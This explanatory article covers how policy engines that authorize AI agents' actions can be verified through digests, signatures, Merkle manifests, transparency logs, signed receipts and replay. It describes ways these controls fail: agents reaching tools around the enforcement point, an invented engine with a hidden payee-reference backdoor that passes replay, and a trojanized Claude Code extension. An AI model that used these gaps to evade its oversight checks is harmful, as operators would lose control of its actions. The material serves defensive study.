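# Trusted Policy Engines for AI Systems and What Can Be Proven About Their Identity, Build, Authorship and Honesty

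## What is a policy engine, and what does it mean to trust one?

A policy engine is a program that takes a proposed action and a policy and returns a decision, such as allow or deny. Some writers call it a policy evaluator or a policy decision point. Companies have long used policy engines to control which employees and programs may access which data. The engines are now also used to control AI agents, which are language models that act by calling other software. An agent can send an email, change a database or pay an invoice, and its operators want something other than the agent to decide whether to allow each action.

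Every later step relies on that decision. If the program on the server is not the one its owner thinks it is, or if it contains an undeclared exception, forbidden actions can go through and appear in the log as permitted. People who depend on an engine therefore ask for proof that the right program ran, that it came from the published source code, that known people wrote it, and that it applies the declared policy. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

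### The path of one tool call

A language model only produces text. To act on that text, software around the model has to find a tool call in it, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, and carry it out. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a tutorial for Amazon's agent platform, gives the example of an agent refunding a customer 500 dollars. The agent sends a gateway a short message in JSON, a common text format for structured data, with the name of the refund tool and the amount. The gateway holds the message while the policy engine looks for a rule that applies. One rule permits refunds below 1,000 dollars, so the engine allows the call and the gateway forwards it to the refund software. The engine denies any call that no rule permits, so the gateway blocks a request for 2,000 dollars. The platform logs both decisions.

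In this example, the gateway is the enforcement point, the component that carries out or blocks the action according to the engine's decision. The engine and the enforcement point can fail separately. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) points out that an engine that answers allow or deny does not guarantee that the action passes through a controlled channel. If the agent can reach the refund software by another route, even a perfect engine can't block the refund. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies at least six places for the enforcement point, each with its own blind spot. A guard next to the model can inspect tool names and arguments with little overhead, but it misses calls made outside the monitored path. A guard at the operating-system boundary controls files and processes but has little information about whether an action is a refund.

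One remedy is to make the tool refuse unapproved work. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a system that issues signed permits, each for one exact request. The executor, which is the component that carries out actions, does nothing without a permit. In Fatmi's tests, none of 10,000 direct calls without a permit succeeded. However, the tests ran on a single machine and used an executor that Fatmi had built to check for permits.

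Many designs allow more than two answers. In *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026), the enforcement point intercepts the call, obtains and logs a decision, and then returns an error, asks a person for approval, or runs the tool, cleaning up the arguments first if necessary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reserves a third answer, review, for actions that are lawful but consequential.

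*Before the Tool Call* (2026) puts the arrangement as a function:

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

Here T is the tool call, P is a record of the agent's identity, capabilities and limits, and Π is the set of policy rules. D is the decision (allow, deny or escalate), and L is a signed log entry. The same inputs must always give the same D, every valid input must get some D, and an expired P or a missing Π must give deny. The paper also requires that T cannot run unless D is allow. The enforcement point must ensure this last condition, because the function cannot, however carefully it is written.

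### Rule-based engines and trained classifiers

Open Policy Agent, or OPA, is a general-purpose, open-source policy engine. An application sends it structured data, and OPA evaluates rules written in a language called Rego and returns the result. Open Policy Agent's *Philosophy* recommends taking policy out of application code so that the people responsible for the policy can read, analyse and change it separately. OPA can run beside the application or inside it as a library, and it can load new rules while it runs. The same OPA program can therefore give different decisions under different rules, so anyone who wants to know how it will behave has to know which rules it is using as well as which program is running.

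Cedar, the language of the refund rule, is a narrower tool that AWS developed for authorization. Each Cedar policy begins with "permit" or "forbid", specifies the requesters, actions and resources it covers, and may add conditions. The engine allows a request if at least one permit policy matches it and no forbid policy does, and denies it otherwise. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) describe an engine that always terminates and always returns the same decision for the same request, data and policies. They wrote it in the programming language Rust and proved properties of its design with the proof assistant Lean.

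Llama Guard, from Meta, does a similar job, but it is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original version. Its prompt contains the policy, written in ordinary English as numbered categories of forbidden content, followed by the conversation. The model answers "safe", or "unsafe" with the numbers of the violated categories. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains that an operator can get a yes-or-no decision by comparing the probability that the first word is "unsafe" with a threshold, and can adjust the strictness by changing the threshold. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* documents a later version with 12 billion parameters and fourteen categories, including one for tool calls that abuse a code interpreter.

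This difference matters for proof because a reader can find the line of a Cedar policy that sets the limit at 1,000 dollars, but nobody can find which of the model's 12 billion parameters implement "non-violent crimes". The threshold also makes proof harder, because an operator who raises it changes the decisions without changing a byte of the model.

Researchers disagree about how large a role such a model should have in the engine. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) holds that a policy function must be deterministic, because otherwise the same course of action could get different decisions on different runs, and an auditor could not reproduce the decision in the log. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes sending clear-cut requests to a rule engine and questions of intent and context to a second, semantic engine. Products already combine rules with models.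 On Amazon's platform, a Cedar rule can test a content classifier's confidence score, as a developer shows in Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*. A proof about the rules in such an engine does not cover the classifier, which also affects the decision.

### Why the engine is trusted code

Computer security uses the word "trusted" differently from everyday speech, where it is praise. In the field's early usage, "trusted components are those that can hurt you", because the system's security can fail if one of them fails (Gollmann, 2006, *Why Trust is Bad for Security*). A component that came with evidence against such failure was called "trustworthy". Gollmann complains that later usage blurred the two terms, so that "trusted code", which meant code with many privileges, began to suggest that the code deserved those privileges.

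A policy engine is trusted code in the older sense that its failure would break the safety guarantee, whether or not there is good reason to have confidence in it. *Beyond Policy Engines* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a checking stage placed between the engine and the action, tested with OPA and Cedar on a spending-limit policy. The stage verifies that the right policy, request and context went into the evaluation, but by design it does not repeat the evaluation itself. When a simulated faulty engine allowed a payment the policy forbade, the stage therefore did not correct the decision.

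The agent need not be trusted code. A confused or hostile agent can propose a forbidden payment repeatedly, and the engine will deny it each time. The main attraction of this arrangement is that safety depends on a fairly small program instead of a large model that nobody can fully inspect. Safety also depends on other components, including the enforcement point, the hardware, and whatever delivers policies and data to the engine. Wang and colleagues describe a case where one policy permits an action and another denies it, but the software that selects policies gives the engine only the permissive one. The engine then allows a forbidden action, even though its answer is correct for the policy it received. Evidence about the engine, however good, would not reveal the fault in the selection software.

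### Source code, digests and signatures

Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read. A compiler translates it into machine instructions, and a linker joins these with libraries into a compiled artefact, the file that runs. The translation drops comments and most names and rearranges much of the rest, and the same source often produces a different file when the compiler version or a setting changes. Hardly anyone reads the compiled file, so reviewers normally check only the source code.

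A digest is a short fingerprint of a file's exact bytes. The usual function for computing one, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, written as 64 characters; the digest of "abc" begins ba7816bf. Changing a single bit of the file produces a very different digest. There are more possible files than digests, so some files must share one. Two files that do are called a collision, and the method is safe only as long as nobody can find one. A dishonest supplier who found a collision between a harmless engine and a harmful one could show reviewers the first and run the second.

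No published attack has come close to finding a collision in full SHA-256, which has 64 steps. Cryptographers measure progress by how many steps they can attack. *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised the record from 31 steps to 37, the first advance in twelve years. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still puts the limit of practical attacks at 31 steps.

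A digest depends only on bytes, so two inputs with the same meaning can have different digests. Fatmi gives the example of one email request written three ways, with the fields reordered or an empty field added. Hashed directly, the three versions would have different digests, so Faramesh first rewrites every request into a standard form. Likewise, two compiled copies of an engine that differ only in an embedded date behave alike but have unrelated digests. The digest of a source file also has no visible relation to the digest of the artefact compiled from it.

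A digital signature links a digest to the holder of a key. The signer has a private key, which they keep secret, and a mathematically related public key, which they publish. A program computes the signature from the digest and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the digest. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that they were the key's rightful owner or had read the code.

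Signatures also depend on mathematics that AI systems have begun to attack. In a joint statement of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that tests of unreleased models had exposed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards body, and both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. The US National Security Agency spoke of a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. An attacker who breaks a signature scheme can sign a malicious update in the supplier's name, so a policy engine's signature can be trusted only while its algorithm remains secure.

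### Five claims that are easy to run together

"We have verified the engine" can mean any of the following.

- **Identity:** these bytes ran.
- **Build:** these bytes came from this source code.
- **Authorship:** these people or AI systems wrote and approved the source code.
- **Correctness:** the program implements the policy.
- **Honesty:** the program applies the declared policy on every input, with no concealed exception.

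Suppose a bank computes the digest of the engine on its server, and it matches the one on the supplier's website. That is good evidence of identity. But if the supplier compiled the file from a private copy of the code with one extra change, the build claim is false, and the bank can't detect this by comparing digests. If the supplier did compile exactly the public source, but a thief had already altered that source using a stolen developer account, the build claim is true but the authorship claim is false. Authorship can also be unknown when nothing else is wrong, since an anonymous volunteer may write a flawless engine. And a flawless, honest engine doesn't help the bank if its server runs a different file.

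Known authors make mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested two separate implementations of their checking logic against each other on 72 scenarios. A later review found that both could still approve an otherwise valid payment request with a required field deleted. Comparing them had not revealed the defect because both shared it. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a smaller mistake. It states the requirement as refunds of "$500 or less", but its Cedar rule permits only amounts below $500, so a refund of exactly $500 gets the wrong answer. This is a failure of correctness against the stated requirement, but hardly one of honesty, because the engine does what the published rule says and anyone can read the rule.

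Correctness and honesty overlap, because an engine that gave the right decision on every possible input would have no hidden exceptions. In practice, people usually check only the inputs they think of, and whoever plants an exception will choose an input that the people checking are unlikely to think of. A planted exception can therefore stay hidden for years, while an accidental error has some chance of turning up in daily use.

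### An invented example: the payment-limit engine

The following engine is invented. A company lets an AI agent pay invoices, and the declared policy is to allow payments up to and including 1,000 and to deny the rest. The published source code amounts to this:

```
decide(payment, policy):
    if payment.amount <= policy.limit: return ALLOW
    return DENY
```

The binary on the company's server behaves as if someone had written this:

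```
decide(payment, policy):
    if payment.payee_reference == SECRET: return ALLOW
    if payment.amount <= policy.limit: return ALLOW
    return DENY
```

A payee reference is the short text by which a recipient recognises a payment. Only the person who planted the extra line knows the secret reference. Amazon's tutorial tests its refund rule with two requests, one for 500 and one for 2,000. This engine would pass both tests, allowing the first request and denying the second, and it would pass any other test that used ordinary references. When a request to pay 80,000 arrives with the secret reference, the engine allows it, the enforcement point correctly follows that decision and pays, and the log records a permitted payment.

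The digest of the engine's running file may match the published digest, the supplier's signature may be valid, and the developers of the public source may be well known and blameless. The build claim fails first, because the extra line is in the binary but not in the source. If the same person had put the line in the public source, perhaps disguised as a fix for a rare payment format, the build claim would hold too, and only people who review the code or test and analyse what it does might catch the line.

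## How is an engine's identity tied to its compiled files?

A digest can serve as an engine's identity because it depends on the contents of the engine's files. People usually identify a program by its name, its version number or the store that supplied it, but someone who controls the store or steals the right credential can attach the same name to different bytes. A digest identifies the engine reliably only if someone computes it over every file that affects the engine's decisions and compares it with a value that an attacker could not also have changed.

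### The altered Claude Code extension

Users of the AI code editor Cursor can install extensions from a marketplace that Cursor runs. One popular extension connects the editor to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On 29 October 2026, from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, the marketplace distributed altered copies of this extension to at most 5,000 users. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Cursor as saying that the attacker used a stolen credential to place the copies "directly on the cache" from which the marketplace served its files.

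The attacker started with an access key and did not need to break into Anthropic. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, Cursor had issued the key to Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for others, and Fireworks had exposed it. The key gave access to old coding sessions, some of which contained further credentials, and the attacker used these to get into Cursor's internal tools.

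Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) quotes an analysis by Calum Hall, chief executive of the security firm Phorion. The attacker had added a function to the start of extension.js and left the rest looking like the standard extension. The function ran as soon as the editor loaded the file and tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to the machine, although a key step failed on many computers. Infobae's *Hasta 5.000 usuarios de Cursor instalaron una versión falsa de Claude Code* (2026) reports that StepSecurity, another security firm, found the altered copy was about 7 KB larger than the previous clean version.

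A user would have found nothing wrong with the listing. It was in Cursor's own marketplace under Anthropic's name, and the version numbers, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, looked like ordinary updates. "Checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real," Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Help Net Security. Phorion first traced the package to the wrong store, Open VSX, an open registry that several editors use. Menow's *Claude Code* says Phorion corrected its report on 31 October, and advises readers to establish the version, store and installation date because the extension's name is not enough. With a published digest of the genuine package, a user could have checked the file directly.

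Attackers can also obtain a trusted name without stealing anything. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Cursor and similar editors were recommending extensions that did not exist on Open VSX, because the editors had inherited a recommendation list from Microsoft's store. Anyone could have registered the missing names. Koi, the security firm that found the problem, registered some of them first. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* reports that one harmless placeholder drew more than 500 installations, although its description called it a placeholder. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* describes a 2025 case in which an attacker copied an extension's name exactly and changed one letter of its developer's name, replacing the lowercase l in "Blanco" with a capital I, which looks identical in Cursor's font.

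None of these extensions was a policy engine, but companies download engines and their plug-ins from similar registries, usually by name and version.

### What to include in the identity

An engine usually consists of several files. When the main binary starts, a program called the dynamic linker loads shared libraries into the same memory, and code in a library can change a decision as easily as code in the binary. Suppose the payment-limit engine uses a library called libdecimal to read amounts. A copy of libdecimal that reads 80,000 as 80 would make the engine allow the payment, even though nobody had changed the binary or the rule.

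Some code also needs another program to run it. The file extension.js was JavaScript, which the Node runtime executes. OPA can compile its rules to WebAssembly, a portable instruction format that also needs a runtime. Changing the interpreter or runtime can change the result of the same code, so the engine's identity should include the interpreter's or runtime's digest too.

The policy bundle (the rules and their accompanying data) also needs its own digest, because a version label has the same weakness here as in a marketplace. In a sample log entry from Fatmi, a SHA-256 digest identifies the data the engine consulted, but only the label "policies:v12" identifies the policy. If someone can edit version 12 in place, the decisions can change while the label stays the same.

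An engine's behavior also depends on its configuration and command line, which are easy to overlook. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes a program that checks signatures on "agent cards", the documents AI agents use to introduce themselves to one another. If an administrator starts it with `--sigstore-audit-mode=true`, the same binary still runs every check and logs the failures but blocks nothing. Some environment variables can also change what a program does without changing its binary. On Linux, LD_PRELOAD makes the dynamic linker load an extra library ahead of the others.

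Red Hat also describes an identity that covered too little. An earlier version of its system verified each running agent but not the card it served. An attacker could have replaced the card in storage, and the agent would still have passed the check.

### A manifest and its Merkle root

A manifest lists the items and their digests. The payment-limit engine's manifest might look like this, with made-up digests shortened to four characters.

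| No. | Item | Path or content | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main binary | /opt/pay/engine | a41c |
| 2 | Shared library | /opt/pay/libdecimal.so | 5e90 |
| 3 | Shared library | /lib/libc.so | c7d2 |
| 4 | WebAssembly runtime | /opt/pay/libwasm.so | 08fb |
| 5 | Policy rules | /etc/pay/limit.wasm | 9d36 |
| 6 | Policy data | /etc/pay/limit.json | 4ac8 |
| 7 | Configuration | /etc/pay/engine.conf | e215 |
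| 8 | Command line and environment | engine --enforce | 3b7a |

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, reduces such a list to a single digest. Each item first gets a leaf, and each pair of neighbouring values then gets a parent:

leaf = H(0 ‖ digest ‖ name)

parent = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

Here H is SHA-256 and ‖ joins the pieces end to end. The leading 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a parent as a leaf. The eight leaves are hashed in pairs into four parents, then two, then the root, which can serve as the engine's identity.

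Now suppose someone replaces libdecimal with the copy that misreads 80,000.

| Value | Items it covers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest of libdecimal | 2 | 5e90 | f318 |
| Leaf | 2 | 71aa | d04e |
| Parent | 1–2 | 2c8f | 96b3 |
| Parent | 1–4 | e60d | 1f72 |
| Root | 1–8 | b93a | 47c5 |

The tree has fifteen values, counting leaves, parents and root. Four of them change, including the root, so a company that compares only the root will notice the replacement.

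A plain digest of the whole manifest would also have changed, and for eight items it would be simpler. The tree is useful when the list is long or when someone wants to check one item without the rest. To check libdecimal against the trusted root b93a, a company needs the library file and three other values: the leaf for item 1, the parent of items 3 and 4, and the parent of items 5 to 8. It computes the root from these and compares the result with b93a. An untrusted server can supply the three values, because wrong ones would produce a different root. For a list of a million items, twenty values are enough.

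The root covers only the files listed in the manifest. If the manifest omits a plug-in, anyone can change that plug-in without changing the root. On Linux, an administrator can compare the manifest with the kernel's list of files mapped into the engine's memory. This will usually reveal an omitted library, but not a configuration file that the engine read at startup and then closed.

### When the hashed files are not the code that runs

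Suppose a launcher reads /opt/pay/engine, computes its digest, finds that it matches, and asks the operating system to start the file at that path. The operating system then opens the path again, so an attacker who can write to the folder can swap the file between the check and the launch. The launcher will then have approved one file and started another. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

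The same gap can mislead an auditor even without an attacker. If an administrator updates a library while the engine is running, the engine typically keeps using the old copy in memory until it restarts. An auditor who hashes the files before the restart will get the digest of code that the engine has not run yet.

The usual remedy is to check the bytes as the computer loads them. The Linux feature fs-verity, for example, makes a file read-only and builds a Merkle tree over its blocks. The kernel checks each block against the tree's root when reading it from disk.

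In the Cursor attack, the attacker put the altered copies straight into the cache, between the publisher and the user. An inspection when Anthropic submitted its extension would have been too early to catch them. A check on the user's computer just before installation would have examined the files that were about to be installed.

A program can also fetch code after someone has measured it. Pluto Security analysed a family of malicious extensions in which every version takes its instructions from a live server rather than from its own package. The server's operator can therefore change what an extension does without changing its digest. Legitimate engines also download new rules while running. This is compatible with a fixed identity for the program if the engine checks the digest or signature of each download and the log records which policy digest was in force for each decision.

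Many WebAssembly runtimes use just-in-time compilation, translating a module into machine instructions in memory, so those instructions may never exist as a file. If the runtime and the module both match the manifest, the instructions should be correct. But other code in the same process may be able to overwrite them later, and no file digest would reveal the change. Some runtimes also save the translated code to disk and reuse it at the next start, in which case the saved copy belongs in the manifest. An operator can avoid most of these problems by translating the module beforehand, listing the result in the manifest, and preventing the process from creating new executable memory.

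Finally, an engine's report of its own digest is worth very little. The dishonest payment-limit engine would need only one more function:

```
report_identity(): return PUBLISHED_ROOT
```

The measurement therefore has to come from something the engine cannot alter, such as the operating system that loads it. If the machine's owner is also under suspicion, the operating system cannot be trusted either, and the measurement has to come from the hardware, through remote attestation.

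### Where does the expected digest come from?

A measured digest is useful only when compared with a trusted one. Many download pages show a digest beside the file, which helps detect damage in transit but does little against an intruder who can edit the page. If Cursor's marketplace had displayed digests computed from the files in its cache, the altered extension would have matched its digest.

Another method is to record the digest at the first installation and raise an alarm if it changes. This works for an engine that should stay the same for months, but badly for software that updates itself, because every genuine update changes the digest. The altered extension arrived under new version numbers, so nobody would have expected the old digest.

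The supplier can instead sign the expected digest with a key that it keeps away from the download server. An intruder who controls only the server cannot produce a valid signature for an altered file. But someone could steal the signing key, and the supplier itself may be dishonest or under pressure. Such a supplier could send one customer a special build with a valid signature, and that customer would have no easy way to learn that everyone else had received a different file.

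### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a public list of released builds. The operator can add entries but cannot remove or change any without detection. The entries are the leaves of a Merkle tree, and the operator regularly signs the current root and the number of entries. Someone who holds a build can ask for a short proof, like the three values for libdecimal, that its digest is in the list. Someone who saved last month's root can ask for a proof that today's list begins with last month's, unchanged.

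Suppose the payment-limit engine's installer rejects any build that is not in the log. An attacker who wants to give one bank a special build must then list it in the log, where everyone can see it. A supplier that watches the log will notice a release it did not make. If the supplier is the attacker, customers and researchers can still see a build that nobody else has received and demand a copy.

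The log operator might help the attacker by showing the bank one list and everyone else another. The two lists would have different roots, so the bank can detect this by comparing its root with the roots others see. Some logs arrange this comparison in advance by having independent witnesses countersign each root. The bank's software then accepts only a root that enough witnesses have signed.

Red Hat uses a public log called Rekor for its agent cards. Its software checks that a card's signing is recorded in the log and that the signer is the expected one. The second check is necessary because many parties can write to a public log, so an entry alone does not prove approval. However, to let teams adopt signing gradually, the software accepts cards that have no signature, even when it is enforcing the rules. As long as that exception lasts, an attacker who can replace a card can avoid both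 checks by supplying an unsigned one.

A log is also useful only if someone reads it. The altered Claude Code extension was available for about eleven hours, and its code ran the first time an editor loaded it. If the attacker had been able to log the altered copies, a supplier who checked the log once a day might have found the entry only after the last victim had installed the extension. Removing the extension would not have repaired the damage either, because the extension left behind separate scripts that kept running.

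### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has built a transparency log into Private Cloud Compute, a large system of servers that handles requests too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone or Mac. According to Apple's June 2024 description, it records measurements of all the software that runs on these servers in an append-only log. Before sending a request, the user's device obtains a hardware-signed statement of what a server is running and encrypts the request only to servers whose software is in the log. A server running a special build for one user therefore could not read that user's request unless Apple had publicly listed the build.

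The design also addresses several gaps between measured files and running code. A server can run only code on a signed list that nobody can change while the server is running, and it cannot create new executable code through just-in-time compilation. Apple promised to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant updates became available. In October 2024 it also released the source code of some components and a tool that lets researchers run the server software on a Mac. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini, and that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute.

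Apple publishes the images because a matching measurement shows only that a server loaded the same bytes as those in the log. Someone still has to find out what those bytes do. The supplier of the payment-limit engine could log the version with the secret payee reference, and every customer's check would succeed. But the log would ensure that all of them had the same file, so if one customer discovered the exception, the others could tell from the digest that their engines contained it too.

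## What does a signed decision record prove?

Customers of the payment-limit engine can use a published digest to check that they all have the same program. They need a decision record, also called a receipt, to find out what the program decided last Tuesday, which limit was in force, or what the agent had requested. The engine, or a program running beside it, writes and signs a record each time the engine makes a decision.

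### The fields of a record

In its simplest form a record is

r = (H(E), H(P), H(x), d, σ), where d = E(P, x)

E is the engine, P the policy and x the input, meaning the proposed payment and anything else the engine consulted. H is the hash function, d the decision, and σ a signature over the other fields. Most designs also include a digest of the previous record.

| Field | In the payment-limit engine | What a reader can check |
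|---|---|---|
| H(E) | The Merkle root of the engine's files | Whether a given copy of the engine is the one the record names |
| H(P) | The digest of the rule and the limit | Whether a policy file produced later is the one the record names |
| H(x) | The digest of the payment request | Whether a request produced later is the one the record names |
| d | ALLOW or DENY | Whether the enforcement point obeyed, and whether a second run agrees |
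| Previous record | A digest | Whether someone altered, removed or reordered earlier records |
| σ | A signature | Whether a holder of the key signed exactly these fields |

Most of these checks need the original files, so somebody has to keep them. The input digest then protects an investigation against substitution because, as *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) argues, a different input produced later will not match the digest unless the party producing it has found a collision. The digest does not keep the input secret, though. If the input is a whole amount from 1 to 1,000, anyone with the digest can hash every amount in that range and see which one matches.

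Practical formats have more fields. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems that control agents' actions, requires each record to include the tool and its parameters, the session, the people and agents involved, the matched policy, any human approval and the outcome. It does not require a digest of the engine.

The signature authenticates someone's assertion that d equals E(P, x), but it does not establish that the assertion is true, which is what a reader most wants to know. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of the general point. The same correctly signed statement could appear in two worlds, true in one and false in the other. A verifier with no other evidence receives the same bytes in both, so it can't be certain of answering correctly in both.

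A signed record can contradict the evidence it cites. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system that records decisions about the actions of two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Zhou used a valid key to sign receipts that disagreed with the log entries they cited, for example about the decision or the tool. The verifier at first accepted five such receipts because it checked the signature but didn't compare the copied fields with the log entries. Adding this comparison fixed the problem.

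Another fault in the same system arose before anything was signed. The software that translated Codex's requests joined a command's arguments with spaces, so a command with the single argument "a b" got the same digest as one with the two arguments "a" and "b", even though the two commands print different text. No later check on the receipt can recover the difference, because H(x) covers only the translated request.

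### Hash chains

The link to the previous record turns a pile of records into a hash chain. Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, in *Accountable Virtual Machines* (2010), compute the link for entry i as

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ sᵢ ‖ tᵢ ‖ H(cᵢ)), with h₀ = 0

where s is a sequence number, t the type of entry and c its content. Suppose record 42 is the payment of 80,000 and somebody later changes the amount to 800. The digest of the content changes, so h₄₂ changes, and so does every link after it. An auditor who recomputes the chain will find the break at record 42.

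But the hash function is public, so an operator with full access can also recompute every later link, and can sign the new records if it holds the key. The audit log in *aiAuthZ* (2026) has a function that returns the newest link so that operators can store it somewhere they cannot rewrite, such as a transparency log. Without an outside copy, there is no evidence of a complete rewrite.

Cutting off the end of the log is easier still, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. Zhou tested this with a log of 600 entries and an outside copy of the link at entry 400. The copy exposed a cut to 350 entries but not a cut to 550. The newest records, which are often the ones in dispute, therefore have the least protection.

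### A receipt that states whether the record is safe on disk

Records can also be lost by accident. If an engine answers "allow" and the power fails before the record reaches the disk, the payment goes through but its record is lost. To address this problem, Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a prototype called RuntimeGuard-AI V2, whose signed receipts show whether the record had reached storage when the engine replied.

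For a new request, the prototype evaluates the policy, assigns the next sequence number and appends the record to a log. Depending on the mode, it waits for the operating system to confirm the write or marks the receipt as not durable. It signs only after this step. If a write fails, the engine stops, because continuing would leave a gap in the numbering that auditors could not later explain. A separate program groups finished records into Merkle trees and signs the roots, each linked to the one before. Auditors check the roots with a public key they obtained independently.

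Beshane's tests covered half-written and corrupted entries, missing sequence numbers, reused request names with changed content, altered roots, and signatures made with an attacker's key. The benchmarks measured the overhead of waiting, using four threads and 2,048-byte prompts on an Apple M4 Pro.

| Mode | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only | 0.94 microseconds | 1,717,597 |
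| Signed receipt, no wait for the disk | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Signed receipt after the disk write | 16 milliseconds | about 242 |

Waiting for the disk cut throughput by a factor of about 112, to 242 decisions a second, which is probably plenty for a company that pays invoices. The figures come from one machine and one simple text-matching policy, so they are weak evidence of how a large service would perform.

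An earlier version of RuntimeGuard-AI was meant to provide zero-knowledge proofs, but its proof circuit was a dummy, and Beshane removed it. The new paper states that a signature "does not prove that model inference or arbitrary policy code executed correctly". The prototype computes the policy digest from the same bytes that the evaluator reads, which stops a caller from attaching the wrong label to a policy. But Beshane's design assumes that the running program can be trusted, and in the payment-limit engine that program is under suspicion. Removing that assumption would require something like hardware-signed evidence of execution.

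### Replay and its conditions

A reader who doubts a decision can replay it by fetching the engine, policy and input that match the digests in the record, running the engine, and comparing the new decision with d.

Rhodes and Kang (2026) prove in *Proof of Execution* that replay ends with the same result and the same lasting changes as the original run if three conditions hold: the records pass the paper's checks on form, signatures and links; the interpreter is deterministic, so that identical inputs always lead to the same next state; and every step has declared everything it depends on. The proof goes step by step. Both runs start from the same state, and if they agree up to some step, the same program receives the same inputs there, so they also agree after it.

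It is reasonable to require a rule engine to be deterministic, but much less reasonable to require this of an engine that consults a language model. Even for a rule engine, capturing every input is hard. If the payment-limit engine converted foreign invoices at the current exchange rate, the rate would be part of x, and a replay next month with next month's rate could turn an ALLOW into a DENY. Rhodes and Kang distinguish three kinds of dependency: those that always give the same answer, those whose answers a system can save, and those that nobody captured. The theorem does not cover the last kind. Their validator cannot detect an undeclared dependency from the records, so they treat it as a deployment risk with its own term in their security bound.

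According to the Open Policy Agent (OPA) document *Decision Logs*, a log entry can include the results of functions whose output can vary, such as web requests, so that someone can replay the decision. If these results make the entry too large to upload, OPA drops them and sends the rest. The entry that arrives is genuine, but replaying the decision from it may fail or give a different result even though nobody has cheated.

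"Replay" also covers different checks. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) verifies a receipt when the system issues it, verifies it again from the saved files, and separately reruns the policy. It stores the three results in separate fields. A company that reports a successful replay should say whether it reran the policy or only recomputed the digests.

Rhodes and Kang also attacked their own prototype by replacing, reordering and deleting events and by writing data without permission. They ran 10,000 trials of each kind of attack, and the validator rejected every altered trace. They give this result little weight because the checks reject such changes by construction. They also point out that a valid run under a harmful set of permissions is still harmful.

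### The 7,500 matching replays

*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) reports a larger replay. Its prototype, OpenKedge, uses OPA to judge an agent's proposed changes to cloud infrastructure, such as shutting down a server. In a simulated environment, OpenKedge received 7,500 routine requests and 2,500 unsafe ones. It blocked all the unsafe requests, 2,325 because they broke a rule and 175 because the agent's stated reason contradicted the measurements. A separate script then used the log to reconstruct the 7,500 actions that the system had carried out, and all of them matched.

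This is good evidence that the log kept enough context to reconstruct those actions and that nothing had corrupted it. With no failures in 7,500 attempts, the usual 95% bound puts the failure rate for similar requests below about 0.04%. The replay excluded blocked requests, so the result does not cover decisions to deny. The published formula for a log entry contains the request, its justification, the verdict, the action, and digests of the context and the previous entry. It contains no digest of the policy or the engine, so an auditor would have to find out elsewhere which rules had applied.

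A perfect match shows that a process is repeatable, but an engine with a secret exception can be just as repeatable as one without.

### Replaying the dishonest payment-limit engine

E is the engine built from the published source. E* is the engine on the company's server, which contains the hidden line for the secret payee reference. The policy allows payments up to 1,000.

| Payment | Decision in the record | Replay with E* | Replay with E |
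|---|---|---|---|
| 500, ordinary reference | ALLOW | ALLOW | ALLOW |
| 2,000, ordinary reference | DENY | DENY | DENY |
| 500, secret reference | ALLOW | ALLOW | ALLOW |
| 80,000, secret reference | ALLOW | ALLOW | DENY |

Replaying the log with E* matches the record in every row, and would do so for a log of any length, because the hidden line is part of the program and the program is deterministic. Replaying it with E, the honest engine, differs from the record only in the last row, where the payment has both the secret reference and an amount above the limit. Until somebody makes such a payment, even ten years of records will replay on E without a mismatch.

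If the record truthfully gives the digest of E*, an auditor who loads the engine with that digest will load E*, and the replay will match. To expose the payment, the auditor has to run a copy that did not come from the suspect supplier's build.

Replay can be very effective when the checker has a trusted reference copy. Haeberlen and colleagues used it to catch cheats in the computer game Counterstrike. Each player ran the game in a virtual machine that recorded its inputs and messages, and other players replayed the recording on a clean copy. The researchers examined 26 cheats from internet forums and concluded that replay would detect them all. They tested four in real games, and each time the cheater's recording failed the check while the honest players' recordings passed. Checking one 2,216-second recording took 2,031 seconds.

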